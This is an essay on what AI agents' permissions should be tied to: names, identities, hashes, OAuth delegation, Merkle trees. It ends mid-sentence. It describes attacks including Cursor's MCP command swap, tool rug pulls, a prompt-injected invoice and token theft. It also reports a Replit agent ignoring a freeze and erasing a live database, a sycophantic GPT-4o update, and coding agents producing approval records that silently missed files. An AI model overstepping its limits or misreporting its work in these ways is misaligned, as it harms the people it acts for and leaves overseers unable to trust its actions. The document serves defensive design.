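# What an AI agent's permission should attach to

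## What a grant records and why its target matters

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending an email or paying a bill, and other programs carry them out. Agents mostly act with somebody else's authority, using access such as a company's bank login, a user's files or a customer's mailbox. Someone has to decide what the agent may do, and a program has to enforce that decision. The term for this in computer security is authorization. Shared computers in the 1960s already kept lists of which users could open which files.

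Deciding what a permission covers is harder with AI agents because they keep changing. An employee with a login is much the same person a month later, but an agent may have a new model, different tools and a longer memory under the same name and login. Whether last month's permission still covers the agent depends on what the permission's record points to, which could be a name, a file's exact contents, a test result or a single payment.

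### How an agent comes to act for someone

Take a company with an accounts assistant, an agent that may pay supplier invoices of up to $500. The finance manager chose that limit. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call such a decision a grant: it delegates part of a person's authority to an agent under stated conditions. The company is the principal, the party on whose authority the agent pays. (Older work can confuse here. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the classic 1975 tutorial, used "principal" for the party that receives authority.)

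An invoice for $480 arrives from a paper supplier. The model reads it and proposes an action, which at this stage is only a text request to call the payment tool with a certain supplier, account number and amount. The harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, compares the request with the grant. If the request passes, the harness calls the tool, which sends the order to the bank. The enforcement point is the component that makes the comparison and can stop the action. It may be in the harness, in the payment service or at the bank.

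An agent's permissions are separate from its model's willingness to obey. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what it is permitted to do. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a case where the limit existed only as instructions. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit had been told repeatedly to freeze all changes, but its login still gave it access to the live database. It ran a destructive command and erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, which were later recovered.

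Agents also separate approval from the power to act, which one person used to hold together. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the login session that merged it. With an agent, the agent's own process may hold the login while a reviewer reads the change in another window, so the merge can go through without the reviewer's approval. The paper proposes giving the login only to the component that checks the approval. If the accounts assistant holds the bank password itself, the $500 limit depends on the assistant complying with it.

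### The two ends of a grant

Every grant has to fix who or what may act, and also what that party may do. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, an experimental internet specification for permission certificates, set out five fields that still describe most grants well:

- the issuer, who gives the authority
- the subject, who receives it
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the subject may pass it on
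- the authorization itself
- the dates between which it holds

The subject and the authorization are the grant's two ends. The flag and the dates are conditions on the whole.

The designer can choose how a grant specifies who may act and what they may do. To specify who may act, the company could record the name "accounts-assistant", or an identity that the agent proves with a secret key. It could also record the exact contents of the agent's software, or the software's provenance (a signed record of who built it, how, and from what), or rely on how the agent behaved in tests. To specify what the agent may do, the company could give it a capability (an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it), approve one exact payment, or approve an outcome, such as every March invoice being paid exactly once. Ellison's subject field already allowed a key, a name,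 the fingerprint of an object, or a group in which a set number of parties must agree.

Conditions then narrow the grant. The most common is an expiry date, which is easy to leave out by mistake. Under Ellison's rules, a missing end date counts as infinity, so the permission never expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a cap on how many times agents may pass a task along and a requirement that several people sign. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), a user should also know in advance which actions need separate confirmation. For the accounts assistant, a sensible condition might be to require a phone call before any change to a supplier's bank details.

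### Hashes and signatures

A binding is the recorded link between an approval and the object it covers. A later check can rely only on the binding. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of a log entry reading "Alice approved", which doesn't record which version of the work she saw or which policy applied. The entry may be true and still be useless for deciding whether the next action may go ahead.

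Two basic tools make bindings more precise. One is a hash, or digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from exact bytes. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whether the input is one invoice or a whole program, and changing any byte of the input changes the fingerprint. For example, a system might store the hash of an approved payment record for $480. The enforcement point computes the hash again just before the money leaves, and if the amount has changed to $490, the two hashes differ.

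A hash identifies content, while a signature also shows who vouched for it. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder endorsed those bytes and that nobody has altered them since. Neither is evidence that the bytes are harmless or that the signer would still endorse them.

### One-off and standing approvals

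An approval is an explicit yes, from a person or a designated reviewer, that creates, widens or uses a grant. A one-off approval covers a single action. For example, the assistant receives a $900 invoice and asks whether to pay it, and the finance manager agrees to that payment. A standing approval, such as the rule "invoices up to $500", covers future actions without the assistant asking again.

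Claude Code offers one-time and lasting approval on the same screen. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes", or "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the second answer as a rule and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The rule matches the text of the command, so it still matches after somebody edits the script that the command runs.

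An approval meant for a single action needs safeguards against reuse. The sample approval record in UT Austin's slides contains a hash of the prepared action, the approver's identity, an expiry time fifteen minutes away, and a random number that the system accepts only once. Without that number, a copy of the record could release a second payment.

### The gap between check and use

Any approval comes before the action it covers, and things can change in between. Security engineers call the resulting flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. For example, a program checks that a file is safe, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement. In ordinary software, programmers can often prevent this by combining the check and the use into one indivisible step.

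With agents, the gap can also open between one tool call and the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) hand-labelled 66 multi-step tasks from an existing agent test suite covering banking, messaging, travel and office work. They found a possible gap in 56 of them, where an early step read something that a later step assumed was still true. These are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks, but they suggest that the pattern is normal in agent work. In their messaging environment, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds. The gap can also open within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after a browser agent has picked a button but before it clicks.

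The gap between approval and action is often longer when a person approves first, and with a standing approval it can last weeks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that passes its check and waits in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats the order as already approved will still send it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that an approval can be "authentic yet stale".

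Agents choose their own steps, so much of what they will do is undecided when the principal gives permission. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report and can either process the records locally or send them to an outside service. Both routes finish the job, but only the second discloses the records to a third party, and the agent may choose its route after the principal has given approval.

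The agent itself also changes. Shajari's list of what may change includes the model, prompt, tools, configuration, memory, learned skills and subagents (further agents that the first one directs). For this reason Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, treat the model and its harness together as the holder of the permission. They also note that when a coding agent moves from testing its work to publishing it, the stakes rise sharply even though every component is the same. They present a formal model and do not measure how often such drift causes trouble in practice.

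### Five changes to the accounts assistant

Suppose the finance manager set up the $500 grant in January and everything worked. Then one of the following happens.

1. The payment tool's contents change under the same name. The tool comes from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and the server's operator ships a version that also copies each invoice to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that such forwarding is a new disclosure even if the tool's name and inputs stay as they were.
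2. The provider replaces the model. The assistant keeps its name, login, instructions and tools, but a different model now judges which invoices look genuine.
3. The assistant reads a misleading document. An invoice contains a line stating that the supplier has moved banks, with a fraudster's account number. Nobody has touched the assistant's software, and the payment is for $480, within the limit.
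4. The assistant hands the task to another agent. It passes half the month's invoices to a subagent that the finance manager has never heard of. Limits can also multiply on the way: in Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two buyers, each with permission to buy one, and together they can buy two.
5. The company blocks a supplier after approval. A payment of $480 passed every check on Friday and waits in a queue for Monday. On Saturday the company discovers that the supplier is a sham. The assistant, the tool and the payment record are all exactly as they were.

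Only some of these changes would alter a fingerprint of the assistant's software. Blocking the supplier changes nothing in the agent, so checking the agent alone cannot detect the block.

### Two ways a binding can be wrong

A binding can stay valid after something relevant has changed, in which case the old yes releases an action that the principal would now refuse. It can also lapse when nothing relevant has changed, and then it stops legitimate work or sends the question back to a person. (Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives formal versions of the two matching virtues for approvals of files, under the names soundness and exactness.)

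Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Zhang and Zhang compare binding a permission to a hash of the agent's entire state with binding it to the agent's list of tools. The full hash detects every change, including when the accounts assistant saves a harmless note to its memory. The tool list doesn't detect the note, but it also doesn't detect when the model is replaced or a task is handed on.

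Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often different guards block actions that are still safe after data changes. They built sixteen infrastructure operations on a real database, such as granting a role or promoting a data snapshot into service, and had a second program alter the data just before each action took effect. Some alterations made the action unsafe, such as a snapshot failing its validation, while others were harmless, such as an update to an audit field. The strictest guard blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, and it stopped 100% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. A guard that checked only the relevant record's version number stopped 80% of them, and one that re-tested the stated safety conditions stopped none.

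All three prevented every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered, but re-testing conditions failed to stop any of five other hazards that nobody had written into the conditions. For the accounts assistant, a check that the supplier is on the approved list and the invoice is unpaid would let a payment go ahead after a change to the supplier's phone number. It would also let the payment go ahead after a change to the supplier's bank account, unless someone had added a condition for that. The percentages deserve less weight than the ordering, since they depend on the mix of changes that the researchers scripted. The 80%, for example, is the share of harmless changes that happened to touch the record.

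Needless lapses may not be a safe kind of error, even if each one leads only to an extra question, because evidence suggests that people refuse fewer dangerous commands after answering many prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt partway through a session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not protecting their own code, so the refusal rate for someone protecting a company's bank account may well be higher.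 Neither caveat explains the decline over a session as easily.

People who tire of being asked for permission also write broader rules themselves. By Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had manually created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of those rules allowed almost any command.

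## Names and authenticated identities

The simplest thing a grant can record is the agent's name, such as the entry "accounts-assistant" in a company's list of approved agents. But a name proves nothing about the agent it refers to, and whoever controls that agent can often replace it without the approver noticing.

An authenticated identity is harder to fake than a name. The agent uses a secret key or another credential to prove that it is the registered holder of its name, so an impostor can't get access just by claiming to be the accounts assistant. But the real accounts assistant can change, and its credential will still work.

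### The Cursor case

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A project's files can include a list of MCP servers for the agent to use. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's machine, and sometimes arguments to that command. Cursor required the user to approve each new entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor then attached the approval to the entry's name alone. (The title is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) If somebody later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without requiring approval again.

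The user had accepted one command, but the permission also covered any command that later appeared under the same name. Teams often share project files through a repository, and anyone who could edit the repository could replace the command. The new command then ran every time the user opened the project, with the user's access to source code and cloud accounts.

The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw. When the researchers tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

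The fix replaced a far too loose binding with a slightly too strict one. It asks for approval again even after an added space, which is unlikely to make a server more dangerous. But a check that ignored some edits would need a rule for deciding which edits matter, and an attacker could look for mistakes in that rule. Asking again seems the better choice for a file that people rarely edit. The new check still covers only the entry's text, so if the entry's command runs a script, somebody could change the script without triggering the check.

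### Tools, versions, commands and models

Other software that uses MCP tools can easily make Cursor's mistake. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) explain in *ETDI* that such software often asks for approval the first time it encounters a tool's name, and typically doesn't compare the tool's full definition with the approved one before later calls. The provider controls the server that runs the tool, so the provider can change what the tool does at any time. In their example of what security researchers call a rug pull, a user allows a "Daily Wallpaper" tool to go online and change the desktop background. Weeks later the provider, or someone who has broken into the server, makes the tool search the user's documents for financial files and upload them.

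Two tools can also share a name. A copycat can reproduce a trusted tool's name, description and claimed maker, and neither the user nor the model has a reliable way to tell the two tools apart. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, trace both problems to the protocol, which doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically, so trust depends on a web address or a local file path. Their catalogue of 38 threats includes only those that somebody has carried out, in a laboratory or in real use, which is evidence that the attacks work but not of how common they are.

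A version number offers limited protection because it can stay the same when the code changes. In the wallpaper example, the altered tool keeps the label "v1.0" so that the user isn't asked again. Ordinary programming tools also have movable labels. Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, lets a project's maintainer attach a tag such as "v2" to one exact state of the code and later move it to another. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, have similar tags. People often expect a tag to move, as when they ask for "latest" to get the newest version. But someone who reviews the code behind "v2" and assumes the tag will stay there may end up running code they haven't reviewed.

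Rules that match command text, such as Claude Code's "npm test *", can allow a different program to run, as well as an edited script. The computer looks up the name "npm" in a list of folders and runs the first program it finds with that name.

An agent's model can change in the same way. Most harnesses send requests over the internet with the model's name, and the provider decides which version to run. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version was noticeably more inclined to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. People mostly used ChatGPT for conversation, not to delegate payments, but the accounts assistant relies on its model to judge which invoices look genuine, and a more agreeable model may well be worse at that.

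Some providers also offer dated model names that they promise not to reassign. The promise is useful, but customers can't easily check it, because the model's files stay on the provider's computers.

### Signed tool definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that keeps tool names but does not rely on them alone. The provider writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it. Any change to the definition requires a new signed version.

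The user's software first checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then compares the definition with its record of what the user last approved, which includes the version number and a hash of the definition. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the user has never approved the tool, the software asks.
- If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
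- If the version is the same but the hash differs, it logs possible tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, a policy decides whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.
- If the version and the hash both match, the old approval stands.

A copycat would now need the real provider's private key, and a provider couldn't change a tool's description or permissions under an old version number without triggering a new prompt.

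ETDI protects less against the wallpaper tool than the paper suggests. The signature and the hash cover the tool's definition, but its code runs on the provider's server, where the user's software can't inspect it. A dishonest provider can change the code and keep sending the old signed definition. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. This would reveal a tool that starts asking for more data, but not a payment tool that starts copying each invoice to an outside company, because the requests and answers can stay the same.

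The scheme also has practical drawbacks. Providers have to guard their signing keys, the checks take time, and the scheme is of little use until many providers and applications adopt it. A provider that releases a new version every week would also trigger a weekly prompt for each tool. The paper includes working code and argues for the scheme's security from its design, but it reports no tests against attackers or with users.

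### Why people keep using names

People can read names. A finance manager reading a list of permissions can see that the accounts assistant is allowed to use the payment tool, and might also notice that the marketing assistant is, which is odd. Nobody could do that with a list of 256-bit fingerprints.

A tool's name also stays the same when the tool is updated. When the provider repairs a security flaw in the payment tool, an approval by name covers the repaired version immediately. An approval of exact contents would block the repair, or keep the company on the flawed version, until somebody approved the new one.

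Sometimes the principal means to trust the party behind the name. Someone who lets a phone update its apps automatically, for example, trusts the developers to decide what each update contains. That may be reasonable for a payment tool from a company's own bank but not for a free tool from an unknown developer. In the Cursor case, by contrast, the user saw a particular command and had good reason to think the approval covered only that command. Software can avoid this mismatch by showing people the name but storing a more reliable identifier, as ETDI does.

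### Acting for a user without pretending to be the user

The most common way to prove who is acting, and for whom, builds on OAuth, a standard that many websites use when one service needs access to a user's account on another. The user logs in and agrees to certain kinds of access, and the requesting program receives a token, which it presents instead of a password. MCP's developers have also settled on OAuth, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards.

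If the finance manager gave the accounts assistant their password, the assistant would act as the manager, and neither the payment service nor anyone reading its logs could tell the two apart. Specialists call this impersonation, even when the user agrees to it. South recommends delegation instead, in which the agent proves that it may act for the user but remains identifiable as a separate party.

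OAuth token exchange is one way to do this. For the accounts assistant, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The finance manager logs in to the company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and agrees to let the assistant make payments. The server issues a token that identifies the manager.
2. The assistant's harness proves the assistant's own identity, for example with a private key, and obtains a token that identifies the assistant.
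3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one that works at the payment service.
4. The server checks both tokens, and checks whether its rules allow this assistant to act for this manager. If so, it issues a short-lived token.
5. The harness presents that token with the payment order. The payment service verifies the signature and the expiry time, then decides whether to accept the order.

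The new token would contain fields like these:

- subject: finance-manager
- actor: accounts-assistant
- audience: payment-service
- scope: create payments
- expiry: ten minutes after issue

With the actor field, the payment service could let the manager change a supplier's bank details but refuse the same request when it comes through the assistant. Under impersonation, the service cannot apply such a rule.

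The token doesn't contain the $500 limit. OAuth scopes are often broad labels, so the payment service, or a gateway in front of it, would have to store and enforce the limit. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions.

Delegation is harder to record when agents delegate to other agents. The token exchange standard allows one actor field inside another, so a token can list the subagent, then the assistant that called it. But services are supposed to base their decisions only on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as background information. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by a community group within the foundation, describes a request that starts with a person and passes through several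 agents, after which the last service may see only that it came from "Agent D". The group also asks whose permissions should apply when an agent works for a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. OAuth is designed for one user granting access to one program, so it doesn't specify whose permissions apply in that case.

Tokens can also be stolen. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, so a thief's payment order would still list the accounts assistant as the actor. One remedy is to tie the token to a private key, so that a copy is useless without the key. Another is to make the token expire quickly. The OpenID group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent tasks, but its members have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens.

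### Whose agent it is

Proof of an agent's identity is of limited use if nobody knows who is responsible for the agent. South gives the example of MCP, which let any program register with a server and receive an identifier automatically. Nothing linked the identifier to a developer, a company or anyone else who could be held responsible for the program's actions.

NIST says agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. The OpenID group calls distinct identities for agents its most important recommendation. It wants every log entry to include a verifiable link to both the agent's software and the person or organization behind it. According to Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies also advise companies to treat each agent as a distinct identity.

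In practice, however, members of the OpenID group report that private equity firms have let AI assistants read email and documents under partners' logins while investigating possible acquisitions, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes, with no count of how many firms do this, but NIST also describes credential sharing as a common pattern. It is often the quickest way to get an agent working.

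Separate identities make it easier to shut an agent down. If the accounts assistant misbehaves, the company can revoke its credentials and leave the finance manager's login alone. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and remove employees' accounts across many systems at once. South describes a draft extension that would do the same for agents, recording an owner for each and removing the agent's access everywhere when the company retires it.

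For agents running on a company's own machines, the SPIFFE framework can issue short-lived identity documents and renew them automatically. This works because the company controls the infrastructure and can confirm which program is running where. A supplier's agent is harder to verify because it runs on machines the company doesn't control. The OpenID group proposes networks of trusted authorities that publish signed information about which organizations may issue agent credentials.

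*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger proof of identity, because a key proves only that someone possesses it, not who is operating the agent or which code is running. The system checks the operator's biometric data, records the link between owner and agent on a blockchain, and uses a cryptographic proof to show that the running program matches a registered fingerprint. A prototype verifies such proofs in milliseconds. The program itself becomes the identity, so an update would presumably require a new registration. The scheme therefore loses one of the main attractions of a name, which can stay the same when the program changes.

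### How much identity can settle

An identity check would catch at most one of the five changes to the accounts assistant. If the provider replaces the model, the assistant keeps its key and the authorization server keeps issuing tokens. If an invoice contains a fraudster's account number, the token is valid, the actor field is correct, and the log accurately records that the accounts assistant paid $480 for the finance manager. An altered payment tool or a newly blocked supplier doesn't affect the assistant's identity either. The handover to an unknown subagent might fail the check, but only if the subagent has to use its own credentials instead of the assistant's.

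Identity is more useful after something goes wrong. The company can find out which agent made the payment and on whose authority, and can stop it from making another. But a log entry doesn't recover the money, and it may be a while before anyone reads it. Enterprise Security Tech's account of the agencies' guidance describes compromised agents that approve payments or modify contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs.

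Several readers raised a related objection in comments on NIST's August post. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued that identifying an agent and granting it access does not establish whether it has authority for a specific consequential action, and that a system should determine this before the action runs. Another reader observed that an agent's work can drift from what the user originally allowed even when every identity is known and every individual authorization is valid.

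Defenders of identity mostly accept this. The OpenID group acknowledges that its proposed trust framework doesn't replace permission enforcement or address prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads redirects its behaviour. SpruceID, an identity company that also commented to NIST, argues for combining defences so that even if an injection succeeds, access limits restrict the damage, monitoring can flag unusual behaviour, and identity lets investigators trace each action to a responsible party.

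The OpenID Foundation and SpruceID argue for starting with identity because the other layers depend on it. A payment service can't apply a $500 limit to the assistant if it can't distinguish the assistant from the manager. Monitoring tools that look for unusual behaviour also rely on each login belonging to one party with fairly consistent habits. The argument is sound, although both organisations have an obvious interest in identity technology. It supports requiring identity for a grant, but not the much stronger claim that a grant needs to record nothing else.

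The OpenID group would also separate a lasting identity from temporary permission. Agents would hold no standing privileges. A gateway would issue a narrow token when a task required it, and the agent couldn't renew the token without a new evaluation. This limits how long an outdated permission can last. But if the gateway checks only that the agent is still the accounts assistant, it will keep issuing tokens after the agent's model has changed.

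Whether a changed agent should count as the same agent is still unsettled. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST paper from February, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST asked, among other things, whether agent identities should be fixed or last for a single task, and whether to tie them to hardware, software or organizational boundaries, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. NIST's draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

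The OpenID group distinguishes at least five identities in an agent system: the software, the running copy, the instructions and other context that shape its behaviour, the credential holder, and the person it acts for. The group argues that an agent's identity should include its behavioural configuration, since two agents with the same model but different instructions may act very differently. It says it is unresolved whether an updated agent should keep its identity or receive a new one.

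If the accounts assistant keeps its identity through every update, its logs stay coherent and the company can revoke its access in one step, but any permission that depends on identity alone also carries over to each new version. If each edit to its instructions creates a new identity, its permissions lapse with every edit and its history is spread over dozens of identifiers. A company can avoid the choice by keeping one stable identity for logs and revocation, and separately recording which version of the agent it approved.

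## Content hashes

The most precise record of an approved version is a hash of its contents. A grant can store a hash of the accounts assistant's files, as it can for a payment record, and the grant stops applying if the files no longer match. A provider can point a name or version label at new contents, but not a hash, because nobody knows a practical way to make different files produce the same SHA-256 hash.

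Hashes are easy to compare, but choosing what to hash is much harder because an agent consists of many files, some of them on other companies' computers.

### What to hash in an agent

At least six parts of an agent affect what it does:

- the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model
- the harness itself
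- the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, purpose and inputs
- the dependencies, meaning the libraries, helper programs and online services that the harness and tools use
- the memory, where the agent saves notes from earlier work

Some designs record only labels for these parts. The sample token in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, lists the model as "gpt-4" and the agent's version as "2025-03", and also has a field for stronger evidence. Labels alone have the same weakness as names.

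*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposed putting a hash of the agent's prompt, tools and settings into its OAuth token. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for such tokens.) *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a draft specification, describes the procedure. When the company registers the assistant, the authorization server receives the assistant's full configuration and computes its SHA-256 hash, called the agent checksum. Later, whenever the assistant needs a token, a small library running alongside it recomputes the checksum and sends it to the server. If the two checksums match, the server issues a token that contains the checksum and lasts about five minutes. If they don't, the server refuses, and the company has to register the assistant again.

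The checksum covers the model's name but not its weights or the agent's memory. By default, it also covers each tool's name, description and inputs but not its code, so that programmers can improve a tool without registering the agent again. A stricter setting adds the code.

The recipe also removes differences that shouldn't matter. It strips comments and formatting from code, and blank lines and indentation from prompts, so an added space doesn't end the approval, though it does in Cursor's repaired check. But these differences sometimes affect meaning. If a prompt lists exceptions indented under one rule, an edit that removes the indentation could make them look like exceptions to everything without changing the checksum.

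Anyone who copies the assistant's prompt and tools can compute its checksum, so Goswami also requires ordinary credentials and a private key for each agent. A harder problem is that the library runs on the same machine as the agent, so someone who controls that machine could make the library send the registered checksum regardless of what the agent contains. The design mainly addresses this by hashing the library too, which has the same weakness, and optionally by using hardware that can prove what a machine is running.

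The draft also allows a company's release process to register each new version automatically. The check would then show that the running assistant matches the latest release, which helps detect tampering. But the finance manager may never have seen that release, so the match wouldn't show that they approved it.

### One hash for the accounts assistant

A system can combine the hashes of many parts into one with a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the hashes below it. Suppose the company runs the whole assistant on its own machines. A program first hashes four parts separately:

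- M, the hash of the model's weights
- P, the hash of the system prompt
- H, the hash of the harness and its libraries
- T, the hash of the tools' definitions and code

It then hashes M and P together to get A, and H and T together to get B. Finally it hashes A and B together to get the root:

root = hash(A, B) = hash(hash(M, P), hash(H, T))

The grant only needs to store the root. If someone edits the system prompt, P changes, which changes A, which changes the root. B stays the same, so anyone who kept the intermediate hashes can see that the change was in the model or the prompt.

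The tree also makes one part easy to check. To confirm that a prompt belongs to the approved assistant, an auditor hashes the prompt, combines the result with M, combines that with B, and compares the answer with the root. The auditor doesn't need the weights, which may take up many gigabytes. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so even with 1,000 files the auditor needs only about ten other hashes. IETF's *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a draft for recording how content passes through a series of agents, saves space by storing the full record in a log and putting only the root of a Merkle tree in the token.

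The table shows how each of the five changes to the accounts assistant affects the root. The last column shows the results when the company can hash only the model's name and the payment tool's published definition.

| Change | Company runs the model and tools itself | Other companies host the model and payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool altered under the same name | Root changes | No change |
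| Model replaced | Root changes | No change if the name stays the same |
| Misleading invoice | No change | No change |
| Task handed to a subagent | No change | No change |
| Supplier blocked after approval | No change | No change |

Even in the best case, the root detects two of the five. It could help with the subagent if the payment service required the approved root from every agent that sends a payment, because the subagent's root would differ. The misleading invoice and the blocked supplier are outside the assistant's files.

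The tree also covers only the files listed under it. If the harness loads a settings file that nobody included, someone can edit that file without changing the root.

### Files behind the approved file

Hossen studied this problem in software projects, where people often approve one file that depends on many others. In a typical case, a reviewer approves a deployment file, deploy.yml, which contains the command "terraform apply". Terraform creates cloud servers and access rights from text files. The access rights may be defined only in other files that Terraform loads. If somebody edits one of those files after the approval, the hash of deploy.yml still matches, and the deployment goes ahead with access rights that the reviewer never saw.

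Hossen defines a run's authority set as the approved file and all other repository files that the run's configuration leads to. A binding is sound if it covers every file in that set, and exact if it also covers nothing else, so that only a change to a relevant file can end the approval. Some tools load every file in a directory. For those, a sound binding also has to cover the directory's list of files, or somebody could add a new one unnoticed.

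The paper compares four kinds of binding:

| Binding | What the approval records | When it is sound | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | The path and hash of one file | The run reads only that file | The run reads only that file |
| Authority set | A set of files and one hash over them all | The set includes every file the run reads | The set includes those files and no others |
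| Manifest | The hash of a file that lists other files and their hashes | The list includes every file the run reads | The list includes those files and no others |
| Commit | A snapshot of the whole repository | Always, if the run uses that snapshot | The run reads the whole repository |

A commit binding is the simplest sound option, and Hossen recommends it for any run that can use a fixed snapshot. But it doesn't work for a standing approval, because even a minor saved change to the project creates a new snapshot.

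To find out how often the gap matters, Hossen assembled 20 cases from public repositories and worked out each authority set by hand. The sets ranged from 2 to 44 files. Hossen then went through up to 500 past commits (saved changes) in each repository. Of the 5,251 commits, 542 changed a file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking that file alone would have missed the change.

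These were ordinary edits by developers, not attacks. The share is uncertain because one repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits. Without that repository, the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose only cases where the approved file leads to other files, so the figures don't apply to files that stand alone. Even so, the figures make it hard to defend hashing only the approved file when a run reads several.

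Hossen also demonstrated such edits on local copies of two of the repositories. One edit let a deployed program write to a storage bucket that it could previously only read. The other changed one line in a settings file, which reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Neither edit touched the approved file, so its hash still matched. A hash over the whole authority set detected both edits. The accounts assistant would have the same weakness if the finance manager approved a payment script that read the $500 limit from a separate file.

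### Who chooses the files

Working out the authority set takes effort. Hossen dropped seven of 30 candidate cases because the full set of files was too hard to establish. A coding agent might seem suited to this work because it has usually read much of the repository already.

Hossen tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, on four tasks. The agents had to produce an approval record with a hash over all the files the run depended on. They computed the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file Hossen had identified. But their choice of files varied on one Terraform deployment, which each agent attempted eight times. Codex chose the same correct set every time, while Claude Code chose four other sets, and two of its records covered none of the 42 Terraform files.

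Those two records looked just like the others. Each contained a valid hash, and a checker that relied on it would have accepted any change to the Terraform files. Asking the agents whether one file was enough didn't help much either. They said one file wasn't enough in 44 of 48 attempts at tasks that needed several, but they said the same in 15 of 16 attempts at a task that needed only one.

The test was small and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off. Newer models may well choose files more reliably, but a checker would still need a way to recognize an incomplete record.

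Hossen therefore recommends that the checker compute the hash itself and take the set of files from a source it can verify. This source could be the deployment tool's record of its inputs, a reviewed list in the repository, or a rule that covers whole directories. Directory rules are easy to write but can miss files. In two of the three multi-file tasks, one necessary file was outside the main directories. The agent can still propose a set for the checker to compare with the verified one.

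### Binding a skill to everything it depends on

An authority set includes only files in one repository. Agents also use packages from the internet, online services and skills, which are folders of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose ClosureBound, a system that ties a grant to a skill and everything the skill depends on.

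In their example, a user authorizes version 1.3 of a skill called invoice-pay to make one payment. The skill uses a helper, bank-wire 2.1, but doesn't require that version. Before the payment, the helper updates to version 2.2, which contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient. The invoice-pay folder and its signature haven't changed, so a check on the folder would let the altered payment through.

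ClosureBound would handle the payment like this:

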